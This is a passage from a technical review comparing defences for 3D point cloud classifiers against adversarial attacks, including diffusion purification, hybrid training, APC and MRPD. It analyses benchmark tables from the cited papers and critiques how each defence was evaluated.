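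| Defence | Clean | PGD | AdvPC | AOF | Drop 200 | Adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 75.2 | – |
| SOR | 91.0 | 64.0 | 16.9 | 8.3 | 78.8 | 15.5 |
| DUP-Net | 88.8 | 79.5 | 49.4 | 31.6 | 74.2 | 22.6 |
| IF-Defense | 86.7 | 83.7 | 62.3 | 47.3 | 77.6 | 32.0 |
| Diffusion, always 20 steps | 86.4 | 86.5 | 85.4 | 83.6 | 75.4 | – |
| Ada3Diff | 88.4 | 87.6 | 85.9 | 85.4 | 78.1 | 72.8 |

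Diffusion clearly helps against AdvPC and AOF, which distort the cloud heavily. On five classifiers, including PointNet and DGCNN, Ada3Diff kept accuracy between 83.4% and 88.5% under six static attacks that shift or add points. It helps much less when points are deleted, because a few noising steps leave too little freedom to rebuild a missing part. With 200 points missing, PointNet reached 55.1% accuracy with Ada3Diff, slightly below the 55.5% it reached with IF-Defense.

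The adaptive noise level contributes far less than the diffusion itself. With a maximum of 20 steps, it raised accuracy by 0.5 to 3.1 percentage points over always using 20. Using 10 steps for every cloud was more accurate than the default Ada3Diff on clean clouds and under all five shifting attacks in the comparison, reaching 89.1% on clean clouds and 85.6% under AOF. Zhang and colleagues chose the higher maximum to resist adaptive attacks, but they did not report results for other settings in their adaptive test.

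For that test, they assumed that purification keeps the points in the same order, and ran 100 attack steps using an approximate gradient for the purifier. Ada3Diff's accuracy was 14.8 percentage points lower than under static PGD, while IF-Defense's was 51.7 points lower, at 32.0%. That is less than half of IF-Defense's accuracy on PointNet under its own designers' adaptive attack, although the classifier and attack budget differ.

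Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the best possible adaptive attack. The DUP-Net results support that, since DUP-Net kept 22.6% accuracy under this attack, while PGD had cut it to 0.8% on PointNet with a bound of only 0.05. The 72.8% for Ada3Diff is therefore probably an overestimate of its robustness. The paper's tables include no adversarially trained model, so a comparison with adversarial training requires results from other sources.

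### A test by other researchers

The tests in *3D-ANC*, which proposes a rival defence, include PointDP and adversarial training side by side. The set-up was harder in some ways. PointDP used 5 noising steps instead of 10, and some attacks had much larger limits, such as 0.5 for IFGM and 0.2 for HiT. The paper does not say whether the attacks took the purifier into account. These are the accuracies for PointNet on ModelNet40:

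| Attack | No defence | SOR | Adversarial training | PointDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFGM | 1.6 | 23.6 | 15.1 | 33.2 |
| Perturb | 64.4 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 64.4 |
| Add | 48.7 | 50.9 | 22.0 | 49.2 |
| Drop | 65.0 | 69.0 | 36.3 | 69.1 |
| AdvPC | 17.6 | 20.9 | 4.9 | 23.5 |
| KNN | 30.2 | 36.6 | 4.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoA3 | 8.1 | 51.3 | 1.3 | 72.2 |
| SI | 18.7 | 35.5 | 4.6 | 45.6 |
| HiT | 41.9 | 51.4 | 35.8 | 51.9 |

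Over the first five attacks, PointDP averaged 47.9%, only slightly better than the 45.6% for plain outlier removal. Under AdvPC it scored 23.5%, compared with 69.7% in its designers' own test. The smaller amount of noise and the different attack settings may explain much of this gap, but users would face the same uncertainty because they can't know an attacker's budget in advance.

PointDP trains only on clean shapes, so all nine attacks were new to it. Training this way prevents overfitting to one attack, but accuracy still ranged from 23.5% to 72.2%. PointDP did best against GeoA3, whose small changes along the surface resemble the noise a denoiser learns to remove.

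HiT's changes are different. In this test it spread each deformation over 32 neighbouring points, which move together, while the purifier's noise is independent for each point. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, its average over 32 points has one of only about 0.018, so a shared shift of 0.05 can still show up as a dent. A dented surface is also a plausible natural shape, which gives the denoiser little reason to flatten it. On DGCNN and PCT, purification changed accuracy under HiT by less than three percentage points. (The results for KNN and SI on these two models are less trustworthy. PointDP has identical scores on both models for each attack, and so does DUP-Net, which looks like a copying error.)

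PointDP did better than adversarial training under every attack on PointNet. On DGCNN, it averaged 46.9% over the first five attacks, compared with 28.6% for adversarial training, and on PCT the averages were 61.5% and 41.4%. But the adversarially trained PointNet reached only 15.1% under IFGM, the attack it had trained on, and scored below the undefended model under the other eight attacks. Better adversarial training might therefore have closed some of the gap.

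The time diffusion adds depends heavily on the implementation. In the *3D-ANC* tests, PointDP added about 1.8 milliseconds per object, raising PointNet's time from 0.3 to 2.1 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues, who used a larger denoising network and processed one object at a time, measured 0.68 seconds for 5 steps and 2.8 seconds for 20, plus 0.2 seconds to estimate the distortion. Adversarial training adds no time per object at inference.

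### Newer variants

Later work changes where the denoising happens or how much noise it uses. *PCLD* (2024) draws on PointDP's treatment of the input and also applies diffusion to the classifier's internal layers. *Improving Adversarial Robustness for 3D Point Cloud Recognition at Test-Time* (2024) combines purification with self-training, in which a model keeps learning from its own predictions while in use.

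Two recent proposals address purification in general rather than point clouds specifically. *NADD* (2026) argues that the low noise levels in most diffusion defences preserve clean inputs but reduce robustness to strong attacks, and proposes increasing the noise. *FlowPure* (2025) replaces the random noising with flow matching, which learns a deterministic path from an adversarial example to its clean counterpart. It can be trained on examples of known attacks, which may improve protection against those attacks but makes it less attack-independent than PointDP.

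Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PWAVEP*, object that diffusion defences need clean data and a separately trained network. Their alternative, which needs neither, removes the most suspicious points and smooths out fine detail around moderately suspicious ones. They report a loss of only about 1% on clean inputs. APC, by Jung and colleagues, requires training but corrects a cloud in a single pass. Jung and colleagues' ModelNet40 comparison includes neither PointDP nor Ada3Diff, so it doesn't show whether one pass can match repeated denoising.

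## Training on several kinds of attack: hybrid training and APC

PointDP and Ada3Diff train only on clean shapes. Ordinary adversarial training uses attacked shapes, but it prepares a model mainly for the attack used to generate them. One remedy is hybrid training (HT), which is adversarial training on examples from several kinds of attack.

### Shifted and missing points together

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) measured how well training on one kind of attack protects against another. A PointNet trained on shifted points classified 85.4% of ModelNet40 objects correctly under a shifting attack, but only 45.4% after an attack deleted 200 salient points, compared with 41.9% for an undefended PointNet. Training on deletions instead raised accuracy under the deletion attack to 67.4%, but accuracy under the shifting attack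 was only 79.8%.

Their own method, AMS, chooses the training data for each batch based on the model's current accuracy. It makes two attacked versions of every object, one with shifted points and one with deleted points, and measures the model's accuracy on each kind. If the lower of the two accuracies is above T times the average clean accuracy, the model trains on clean objects and on blends of two objects, which improve general accuracy. Otherwise, it trains on the clean objects and both attacked versions.

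If T is 0.5 and the model's clean accuracy is 90%, the threshold is 45%. A model that classifies 80% of the shifted objects correctly but only 40% of those with deleted points falls below the threshold, so it trains on the attacked versions. Each attack runs for half the usual number of steps, so training takes about as much compute as training on one attack.

The table gives accuracies in percent over four attacks (one that shifts points, one that deletes them and two that add them).

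| Training | PointNet, average | PointNet, lowest | DGCNN, average | DGCNN, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean objects only | 47.7 | 41.9 | 53.7 | 46.1 |
| Shifted points | 75.5 | 45.4 | 78.8 | 66.7 |
| Deleted points | 74.5 | 67.4 | 73.2 | 64.3 |
| AMS | 77.4 | 49.0 | 83.9 | 75.4 |

On DGCNN, AMS had both the best average and the best lowest score. On PointNet it again had the best average, but its lowest score was 18 points below the lowest score of the model trained only on deletions. An attacker who can choose the method would delete points, so AMS is a poor choice for PointNet against such an attacker.

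The attacks in these tests were also fairly mild. Undefended PointNet kept 55.6% accuracy under the C&W shifting attack, while similar attacks cut its accuracy to almost zero in the tests of DUP-Net and IF-Defense.

### A benchmark with a less informed attacker

Ji, Wang and colleagues compared defences under one set of rules in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*. They argue that white-box tests are unrealistic for systems such as self-driving cars because attackers usually can't inspect the models. In their tests, the attacker doesn't know the model's weights or its defence and can't tamper with the training data.

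Ji and colleagues made adversarial examples by attacking a separate PointNet, which they had trained with different settings from the models under test. They then tested eight classifiers on these examples, with and without defences. The attacks could add 100 points, delete 200, or shift each coordinate by up to 0.16.

Many of the attacks transferred poorly, and the undefended classifiers kept 67.1% accuracy on average over all eleven. Perturb reduces PointNet's accuracy to zero when it can use the model's own gradients, but when transferred it left accuracy at 85.6%, compared with 87.6% on clean objects. A defence can hardly improve on that, so part of every high average in this benchmark comes from attacks that fail even without a defence.

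Ji and colleagues sorted existing defences into three groups. Some clean the input, as random deletion and SOR do. Others rebuild it with a network such as ConvONet, the implicit-function model they used for IF-Defense. The rest change the training data, and this is where hybrid training belongs. Their recipe is as follows:

1. Divide the training objects of each class into three equal parts.
2. Add 200 points to every object in one part, delete 300 salient points from every object in another, and attack the remaining part with PGD at a bound of 0.20.
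3. Add all the attacked objects to the clean training set and train the classifier on the mixture.

Each attack supplies about 3,300 examples. All three training attacks are stronger than their test counterparts. The recipe appears to generate the examples once, before training, instead of attacking the model again at every update.

The full defence combines hybrid training with SOR and ConvONet. The table shows PointNet's accuracy in percent. The final column averages accuracy over the eight attacks not used in training, although one of them, IFGM, is closely related to PGD.

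| Defence | Clean | Add | Drop | PGD | Eight other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 71.8 | 59.6 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| SOR | 87.0 | 86.1 | 57.9 | 42.1 | 74.9 |
| IF-Defense | 85.3 | 85.4 | 65.2 | 44.9 | 78.7 |
| Hybrid training | 88.6 | 83.4 | 77.6 | 80.2 | 71.7 |
| All three combined | 87.4 | 87.3 | 80.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |

Hybrid training was much better than the input defences against deletion and PGD. On the other attacks it scored lower on average than SOR, which needs no training. It did worst against two attacks that shift points, L3A (50.3%) and SI (53.1%), which slides them along the surface. IF-Defense also beat it on the eight other attacks with PointNet++ (81.5% against 76.4%) and DGCNN (83.0% against 79.6%). Training on several kinds of attack therefore helped mainly against those attacks.

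Combining hybrid training, SOR and ConvONet works because they have different weaknesses. SOR and ConvONet handle most of the shifting attacks, while hybrid training handles deletion and PGD. When Ji and colleagues removed one component at a time, hybrid training with SOR did almost as well as all three, so ConvONet's rebuilding step added little. Removing hybrid training hurt performance most.

Averaged over all classifiers and attacks, the published scores are 83.45% for the combination, 79.35% for hybrid training and 78.4% for IF-Defense. The hybrid training score is doubtful because on four of the eight classifiers (PCT, CurveNet, RPC and GDANet), its results for KNN and AdvPC match those of IF-Defense to the second decimal. These four also score only 38.7% to 53.9% under PGD, an attack used in their training, while the other four score between 77.4% and 81.4%. Someone probably copied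 results into the wrong rows. On the other four classifiers, hybrid training averages 77.8% and IF-Defense 76.8%.

A shorter table in the same paper has a similar error. It lists 76.26% for hybrid training under SI on PointNet, but that is the score of the combined defence.

Ji and colleagues report that hybrid training was more robust than the other training methods they tried, including ordinary adversarial training, but their main leaderboard has no row for adversarial training. They also acknowledge that hybrid training takes much more computation. Because they attacked a substitute model, the 80.2% accuracy under PGD can't be compared with accuracies under PGD-200, where the attacker uses the defended model's own gradients.

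### APC: a correction for each point

Hybrid training has to start again for every new classifier. Jung and colleagues, who presented APC at the CVPR conference in June 2026, moved the training into a small network that sits in front of the classifier. APC stands for Adversarial Point Counterattack. Given an attacked cloud x′, it predicts a correction C with three numbers for each point, and the classifier receives

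x̃ = x′ + C

APC has 0.2 million parameters, about 7% as many as PointNet, and computes the correction in a single pass:

1. SOR removes outliers from the cloud.
2. For each remaining point, a small network processes the point together with its nearest neighbours, and max pooling condenses the result into a description of the local surface.
3. A further network with max pooling combines the local descriptions into one description of the whole object.
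4. Another network merges each point's local description with that of the object.
5. A three-layer network converts the merged description into a shift for the point.

If an attack lifts one point 0.04 above the seat of a chair, the neighbouring points show where the seat is, and the correction should push the point down by about 0.04. HiT raises a whole patch together, so the neighbouring points have moved too and no longer show where the seat is. The description of the whole object may then help, because it indicates what kind of shape the patch belongs to.

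APC cannot add points. After a deletion attack, it can only move some of the surviving points towards the gap.

### The three losses

For training, Jung and colleagues paired each attacked object with its clean original. They kept the classifier's weights fixed and updated only APC, using the loss

L = L_ce + 5 · L_geo + 5 · L_sem

L_ce is the usual classification loss on the corrected cloud, so it is low when the classifier gives the right answer with confidence. The geometric loss is a one-sided Chamfer distance between the corrected and clean clouds:

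L_geo = average over points p̃ in x̃ of the smallest ‖p̃ − p‖², where p is any point of the clean cloud x

The semantic loss compares the pooled features that the classifier computes for the two clouds:

L_sem = (1/d) · Σ ( f(x̃)ⱼ − f(x)ⱼ )²

where d is the number of features. It penalises a correction that puts the points back near the surface but leaves the classifier with a distorted impression of the object.

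L_geo measures distance only from the corrected cloud to the clean one, so it does not penalise missing parts. APC therefore has to learn to fill gaps from the other two losses.

Jung and colleagues tested the losses separately with PointNet on ModelNet40. Average robust accuracy was 83.6% with the classification loss alone, 84.0% with the geometric loss added, 84.6% with the semantic loss added and 84.7% with all three. When the training set contains attacked objects, the classification loss alone therefore gives nearly all of APC's robustness.

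Restoring the geometry without regard to the classifier is much less effective. Jung and colleagues also tried PD-LTS, a network designed to remove ordinary noise from point clouds. It reached 83.9% against Perturb but only 7.3% against KNN and 8.5% against HiT. Its average of 48.6% was below SOR's.

### How much a second and third attack help

For ModelNet40, Jung and colleagues trained APC on KNN, HiT and Drop, which represent shifting, shape-aware shifting and deletion of points. They used only 30% of the training objects for each attack and another 30% as clean examples. ScanObjectNN lacks the surface directions that some attacks need, so for that dataset they used Perturb, PGD and Drop.

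Separate versions of APC were first trained on one attack each. On ModelNet40, they averaged 86.2% against the attack used in training and 74.8% against the others.

They then varied the number of training attacks while keeping the total amount of training data the same. The results for one and two are averages over the possible choices from the three attacks.

| Training attacks | ModelNet40, clean | ModelNet40, attacked | ScanObjectNN, clean | ScanObjectNN, attacked |
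|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 86.6 | 75.5 | 80.0 | 73.5 |
| Two | 87.1 | 82.2 | 79.8 | 74.5 |
| Three | 86.6 | 84.7 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Some of this rise is automatic, because the average includes the attacks used in training. If accuracy were 86.2% on each of the three training attacks and stayed at 74.8% on the other eight, the average would be about 78%. The measured 84.7% is well above that, so training on more kinds of attack also improved accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Going from one training attack to three gave a much smaller gain on real scans, 2.6 points.

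### Scores on unfamiliar attacks

The published averages on PointNet are 76.1% for adversarial training, 80.1% for hybrid training and 84.7% for APC. Jung and colleagues trained the adversarial baseline on PGD, and both the hybrid baseline and APC on KNN, HiT and Drop. The averages therefore include three attacks used to train APC and the hybrid baseline, and one used to train the adversarial baseline.

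Leaving out all four makes the comparison fairer and leaves seven attacks: Add, Cluster, Perturb, IFGM, AdvPC, SI and GeoA3. The table shows the published averages and the averages recalculated over these seven, in percent on ModelNet40. It includes IF-Defense, which trains on no attacks, for reference.

| Classifier and attacks | Adversarial training | Hybrid training | IF-Defense | APC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
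| PointNet, all eleven | 76.1 | 80.1 | 80.6 | 84.7 |
| PointNet, seven unseen | 81.8 | 82.8 | 82.9 | 85.1 |
| PointNet++, all eleven | 78.5 | 83.3 | 82.3 | 84.9 |
| PointNet++, seven unseen | 82.6 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 86.0 |
| DGCNN, all eleven | 77.6 | 76.7 | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| DGCNN, seven unseen | 82.1 | 80.3 | 83.8 | 84.3 |

On PointNet, APC's lead over adversarial training shrinks from 8.6 points to 3.3, and hybrid training's lead shrinks from 4.0 to 1.0. About three quarters of APC's original lead came from KNN, HiT and Drop. HiT contributed the most, with APC at 85.9% and adversarial training at 51.6%. APC still does best on all three classifiers, but it leads hybrid training by only 0.1 points on PointNet++ and IF-Defense by only 0.5 on DGCNN.

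Hybrid training does worse than adversarial training on DGCNN on both averages. It scored 52.1% under KNN and 72.9% under HiT, almost the same as adversarial training (51.9% and 72.8%), although its training included both attacks. Under Add, it scored 8.9 points lower. On PointNet++, it scored 65.4% under HiT, about the same as the undefended model's 65.3%. Jung and colleagues don't explain these results, but the training settings may have suited PointNet better than the other two classifiers.

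The case for hybrid training is even weaker on real scans. On the object-only variant of ScanObjectNN, four attacks (Add, Cluster, IFGM and AdvPC) were new to all three methods. Hybrid training averaged 69.1% against them on PointNet, 73.6% on PointNet++ and 77.5% on DGCNN. Adversarial training, which had used only PGD, did better on all three models, with 72.9%, 78.0% and 78.6%. APC averaged 77.9%, 83.7% and 80.8%.

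APC has one more advantage in these comparisons. Its input passes through SOR first, while the two training methods received unfiltered clouds. The supplement by Jung and colleagues gives PointNet's averages both ways:

| Defence | ModelNet40, no SOR | ModelNet40, with SOR | ScanObjectNN, no SOR | ScanObjectNN, with SOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 76.1 | 78.5 | 72.9 | 72.8 |
| Hybrid training | 80.1 | 80.9 | 70.3 | 72.9 |
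| APC | 83.9 | 84.7 | 73.2 | 76.1 |

On ModelNet40, APC outperforms adversarial training with or without the SOR filter. On the real scans, its lead is only 0.3 points when neither method uses SOR. Adding SOR made no difference to adversarial training there, so the filter and APC's learned corrections seem to work well only in combination.

On the hardest variant of ScanObjectNN, APC with SOR averaged 68.3% on PointNet, 72.9% on PointNet++ and 74.4% on DGCNN. Adversarial training without SOR averaged 64.8%, 65.1% and 71.4% on the same three models. SOR alone also beat adversarial training on PointNet++, reaching 68.3%.

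APC only slightly reduces accuracy on clean objects. On ModelNet40, it lowered PointNet's clean accuracy by 1.0 point and DGCNN's by 2.7. SOR alone lowered DGCNN's by 2.6, so this filter probably causes most of DGCNN's drop under APC. On the object-only scans, APC kept clean accuracy within half a point of the undefended models.

### Using APC with another classifier

Adversarially training a PointNet does not protect a DGCNN, whereas a purifier can in principle work in front of any classifier. But APC learns from the losses of one particular classifier, so its corrections might work only for that one. To test this, Jung and colleagues trained APC with one classifier, then froze APC and placed it in front of another. They tested it on examples made to fool the new classifier. The table gives average accuracies in percent on ModelNet40.

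| Classifier under attack | APC trained with it | APC trained with another classifier | IF-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 84.7 | 77.2 (from either) | 80.6 |
| PointNet++ | 84.9 | 83.1 (PointNet), 83.0 (DGCNN) | 82.3 |
| DGCNN | 83.4 | 81.5 (PointNet), 81.6 (PointNet++) | 81.4 |

On PointNet++ and DGCNN, the transferred APC lost less than two percentage points and stayed slightly ahead of IF-Defense. On PointNet, it lost 7.5 percentage points and fell 3.4 behind IF-Defense, although Jung and colleagues describe APC as consistently better than the other defences in this test. The larger drop on PointNet may occur because a correction learned with PointNet++ or DGCNN leaves single points slightly out of place, which affects PointNet more than the other two models.

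Even on PointNet, the transferred APC scored slightly higher than adversarial training (76.1%), which retrained the classifier itself. Hybrid training scored higher than both, at 80.1%.

On the object-only variant of the real scans, transferred APC beat every other input defence in the comparison. Its average accuracy was 72.1% to 74.1% on PointNet and 79.0% to 81.6% on the other two classifiers, while IF-Defense averaged at most 50.6%. When the scans included background, APC lost its lead on PointNet, where DUP-Net reached 70.1% and the two transferred versions of APC reached 69.2% and 67.4%.

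APC is also fast enough for real-time use. It took 0.002 seconds per object, about 1/150 of DUP-Net's time and 1/1,600 of IF-Defense's.

### Attacks that ignore APC

In Jung and colleagues' tests, the attacker knows the classifier's weights, but the paper describes no attack that sends gradients through APC. The scores suggest that the attacks did not account for the other defences either. The paper still calls the attacks white-box and describes the results as the most challenging case for a defence.

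Jung and colleagues most likely computed the adversarial examples once, against the undefended classifier, and gave the same ones to every defence. The clearest sign is that PointNet with adversarial training scored 86.0% under Perturb and 85.9% on clean objects. A direct attack is very unlikely to have left accuracy unchanged. Wu and colleagues had measured only 25.4% when they attacked an adversarially trained PointNet directly with Perturb.

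If so, the 84.7% measures how well APC handles an attacker who does not know it is there. The test is equally static for every defence, but it does not show the main strength of adversarial training, which is that it still gives partial protection when the attacker targets the trained model.

An adaptive attack on APC would take little computation. The corrected input is x′ + C(x′), so APC and the classifier form one slightly deeper network, and each attack step needs only one extra pass through 0.2 million parameters. The attacker could treat SOR as a fixed mask, as with DUP-Net, and use query-based attacks if APC's nearest-neighbour step made the gradients unhelpful.

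All of APC's training examples target the classifier alone, so APC has not been trained to correct a cloud designed to mislead APC itself. Its accuracy under such an attack could be far below 84.7%. There is no measured score for APC under direct attack, as there is for adversarial training.

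## Distillation from image, text and 3D teachers: MRPD

*Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MRPD, which adds a few adjustable vectors to a frozen 3D model that has already learned to match point clouds with pictures and captions. MRPD trains these vectors so that the model's features agree with those of three teacher networks. APC, by contrast, puts a small trained network in front of the classifier, and hybrid training changes the classifier's weights. The 3D model's pre-training was itself a kind of distillation, and MRPD adds a second round for one particular set of classes.

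In the MRPD paper's tests, MRPD is more robust on average than adversarial training. However, MRPD also trains on adversarial examples, so it is hard to tell how much of its robustness comes from the teachers.

### The prompts and the teachers

Researchers call these adjustable vectors prompts, by analogy with the text that steers a language model. The student's first layer turns a cloud into a sequence of vectors, and MRPD inserts ten more, called the point prompt. The text prompt consists of three vectors that enter the text encoder together with the name of a class. Training adjusts only these thirteen vectors and three loss weights. The vectors can take any values, so they need not correspond to a real word or piece of surface.

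One training step runs as follows:

1. Project the object into depth images from several viewpoints and pass them to a frozen image encoder, which returns a feature vector.
2. Pass the clean object to a stronger, frozen 3D model, which returns another vector.
3. Pass every class name, together with the text prompt, to the text encoder. This gives one vector per class.
4. Pass the object to the student, together with the point prompt.
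5. Compare the student's vector with those of the teachers and update the prompts to bring them closer.

MRPD scales every vector to length 1, so the dot product of two vectors measures how closely their directions agree. To classify a new object, the student computes its vector and picks the class whose text vector is closest. This doesn't require the image encoder or the stronger 3D model, and users can compute the class vectors once and store them. The defence therefore adds almost no computation at inference, and Gu and colleagues describe it as adding none. The ten point vectors stay in the student and take a little computation, but far less than IF-Defense's 200 optimisation steps.

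The image teacher should be stable, since attacks designed for a 3D model often fail once the point cloud is converted to an image, as Gu and colleagues argue. The 3D teacher provides a reference for the clean shape. The text prompt lets the class vectors move to positions that are harder to attack.

Gu and colleagues built MRPD on PointCLIP V2, a system that uses CLIP to recognise point clouds. Their diagram shows separate 3D encoders for the student and the teacher, but they name neither, so readers cannot reproduce the results from the paper alone.

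### The gate

A teacher can be wrong. If the image encoder mistakes a depth picture of a stool for a chair, the student could learn the same mistake. MRPD therefore checks each teacher's answer by computing a score for every class c:

score(c) = z_ref · z_c / τ

Here z_ref is the teacher's vector, z_c is the text vector of the class, and τ is the constant temperature. That teacher's loss includes an object only if its true class has one of the k highest scores.

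Suppose the products for a stool are 0.31 for "chair", 0.28 for "stool", 0.22 for "table" and 0.10 for "lamp". With k = 1, the image teacher's gate closes and the student learns nothing from that teacher about this stool, though the 3D teacher has its own gate and may still contribute. With k = 2, the image teacher's gate opens and the student learns to imitate a vector slightly closer to "chair" than to "stool".

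Gu and colleagues describe the gate as a check that the teacher is both correct and confident, but it only checks the rank of the true class. A teacher can pass when it barely favours the true class or, if k is above 1, when its top prediction is wrong. The temperature τ doesn't affect this, because dividing all the scores by the same number leaves their order unchanged. Gu and colleagues don't report k or τ. The gate also needs the true label, so MRPD can't learn from unlabelled objects.

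### The contrastive loss

For the objects that pass the gate, MRPD compares every student vector with every teacher vector in the batch:

S_ij = z_student,i · z_ref,j / τ

L = ½ · [ CE(S) + CE(Sᵀ) ]

CE is the cross-entropy loss, with the matching pair as the right answer. CE(S) is low when each student vector is closest to the teacher's vector for the same object, and CE(Sᵀ) is low when each teacher vector is closest to the student's vector for the same object.

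Suppose a stool, a lamp and a bottle pass the gate. The student's stool vector has dot products of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 with the teacher's vectors for the three objects. Dividing these by τ = 0.5 gives scores of 1.6, 0.6 and 0.2, which a softmax converts to probabilities of 62%, 23% and 15%. The loss falls as the stool's probability rises, so training turns the student's stool vector towards the teacher's stool vector and away from the teacher's lamp and bottle vectors.

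This loss treats even objects of the same class as different. If a batch contains two stools, it pushes the student's vector for one stool away from the teacher's vector for the other. With the text teacher, both stools presumably have the same target, the vector for "stool", so the loss pushes each student vector away from the same target it pulls it towards. The probability of matching either stool to its own target can't exceed 50%, so the loss for each can't fall below ln 2, or about 0.69.

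Otherwise, the text loss works much like an ordinary classification loss, since it pulls each object towards the vector of its labelled class. The text loss's gate never closes, because each class vector is closest to itself.

### The learned weights

MRPD combines the losses for the image, 3D and text teachers as

L_total = Σ ( e^(−λ) · L + λ )

where each teacher has its own λ, which training adjusts along with the prompts. The factor e^(−λ) is the teacher's weight. Without the added λ, training could lower the total simply by shrinking every weight towards zero. For a given loss L, the sum is lowest when the weight equals 1/L. A loss of 0.02 leads to a weight of 50, and a loss of 0.8 to a weight of 1.25. The weight therefore reflects how well the student already matches a teacher, which is not the same as how much that teacher helps against attacks.

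Gu and colleagues report final weights of about 55 for the 3D teacher, 47 for the image teacher and 1.2 for the text teacher. They conclude that the model relies mainly on the 3D and image teachers and uses text as a mild regulariser. The low text weight may have a simpler explanation, because repeated classes in a batch keep the text loss well above zero, and this alone would hold its weight down.

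The reported weights also conflict with the stated settings. Gu and colleagues say they kept every λ at −1 or above, which limits each weight to about 2.7, but a weight of 55 requires a λ of about −4. The limit and the weights probably come from different versions of the experiment.

### White-box results

Gu and colleagues took their attack code and default settings from Wu and colleagues. All of these attacks except point deletion target a wrong class picked at random for each object. ADD-CD and ADD-HD add points under a Chamfer and a Hausdorff penalty, respectively. The table gives percentage accuracies in what Gu and colleagues describe as white-box tests.

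| Attack | ModelNet40, no defence | ModelNet40, adversarial training | ModelNet40, MRPD | ScanObjectNN, no defence | ScanObjectNN, adversarial training | ScanObjectNN, MRPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 70.99 | 89.95 | 90.52 | 52.74 | 83.48 | 78.80 |
| PGD | 63.82 | 88.01 | 89.14 | 25.99 | 79.15 | 76.13 |
| Perturb | 0.00 | 68.15 | 80.79 | 0.00 | 69.81 | 72.24 |
| KNN | 51.86 | 85.70 | 87.88 | 4.86 | 63.43 | 72.52 |
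| ADD-CD | 0.04 | 68.60 | 81.36 | 0.00 | 74.15 | 74.74 |
| ADD-HD | 0.00 | 56.81 | 68.31 | 0.00 | 48.82 | 57.08 |
| AOF | 0.00 | 54.74 | 54.86 | 0.00 | 57.29 | 60.06 |
| Drop 200 | 53.04 | 72.45 | 78.32 | 49.03 | 80.40 | 77.72 |
| AdvPC | 0.00 | 32.62 | 39.99 | 0.00 | 40.39 | 48.65 |
| Average of the eight attacks | 21.10 | 65.89 | 72.58 | 9.99 | 64.18 | 67.39 |

On ModelNet40, MRPD outperformed adversarial training under every attack, by an average of 6.7 points, although its lead under AOF was only 0.12 points. MRPD was trained on PGD examples, but excluding PGD raises its average lead to 7.5 points.

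On the real scans of ScanObjectNN, MRPD was on average 3.2 points more accurate than adversarial training across eight types of attack. Adversarial training was more accurate under PGD and point deletion, and its clean accuracy was 4.7 points higher. With attacks spread evenly over the eight types, MRPD would make fewer errors overall only if at least about 59% of scans were attacked. Adversarial training would therefore be the better choice for a robot that is rarely attacked.

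Gu and colleagues claim that MRPD breaks the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy on ModelNet40 is almost 20 points above that of the undefended model, but the undefended model is a poor reference. That model reaches 70.99%, far below the 89.2% of an ordinary PointNet, probably because it had not been trained on ModelNet40's labelled objects. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy by almost the same amount. Measuring the trade-off would require the same prompts trained only on clean objects. On ScanObjectNN, the adversarially trained model reached a clean accuracy of 83.48%, so at least that much was possible, and MRPD fell short of it.

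The low starting point also affects the comparison with input defences, because Gu and colleagues placed them in front of the undefended model. IF-Defense averaged 59.46% under attack on ModelNet40, 13 points less than MRPD. But its clean accuracy was only 62.93%, so the attacks lowered its accuracy by 3.5 points, compared with 17.9 for MRPD and 24.1 for adversarial training. Under AdvPC, IF-Defense reached 47.65% and outperformed MRPD, despite the weaker classifier behind it. A filter in front of MRPD might improve on both, as SOR did with hybrid training, but Gu and colleagues don't report testing this.

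### Transferred attacks

For the black-box tests, Gu and colleagues attacked a separately trained PointNet++ and tested every defence on the resulting adversarial examples. The table includes the accuracy of PointNet++ on these examples, which shows how strong they were against their original target.

| Attack | ModelNet40, PointNet++ | ModelNet40, adversarial training | ModelNet40, MRPD | ScanObjectNN, PointNet++ | ScanObjectNN, adversarial training | ScanObjectNN, MRPD |
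|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 92.06 | 89.95 | 90.52 | 81.51 | 83.48 | 78.80 |
| PGD | 89.79 | 89.42 | 89.55 | 71.20 | 82.55 | 78.87 |
| Perturb | 48.82 | 74.03 | 77.84 | 20.58 | 74.05 | 75.16 |
| KNN | 0.08 | 82.13 | 84.52 | 0.00 | 73.46 | 75.09 |
| ADD-CD | 52.27 | 63.94 | 73.10 | 46.74 | 71.24 | 74.81 |
| ADD-HD | 34.89 | 44.69 | 54.62 | 29.81 | 61.55 | 67.28 |
| AOF | 1.46 | 38.09 | 36.22 | 1.25 | 40.18 | 44.07 |
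| Drop 200 | 88.61 | 77.67 | 83.51 | 82.58 | 81.44 | 77.93 |
| AdvPC | 3.77 | 29.34 | 26.42 | 4.41 | 41.57 | 46.56 |

MRPD averaged 65.72% on ModelNet40, compared with 62.41% for adversarial training. On ScanObjectNN, MRPD averaged 67.47% and adversarial training 65.76%. MRPD's lead was about half as large as in the white-box tests.

Some of the transferred attacks were very weak. On ModelNet40, PGD lowered PointNet++'s accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points, although the attack had full access to that model. On ScanObjectNN, deleting 200 points raised PointNet++'s accuracy. Wu and colleagues had reduced their own PointNet++ to 0.00% accuracy with Perturb and 7.24% with ADD-CD, but in the MRPD tests the model kept about half of its correct answers under these attacks. High scores against these examples are therefore weak evidence of robustness. Without PGD and point deletion, average accuracy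 on ModelNet40 falls to 58.8% for MRPD and 55.4% for adversarial training, and the gap between them hardly changes.

AOF and AdvPC, two attacks designed to transfer between models, reduced the accuracy of MRPD and adversarial training the most on ModelNet40. Adversarial training was slightly more accurate than MRPD under both attacks. A black-box attacker who could choose the method would choose AdvPC, which left MRPD with 26.42% accuracy and adversarial training with 29.34%.

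### Whether the attacks targeted the finished model

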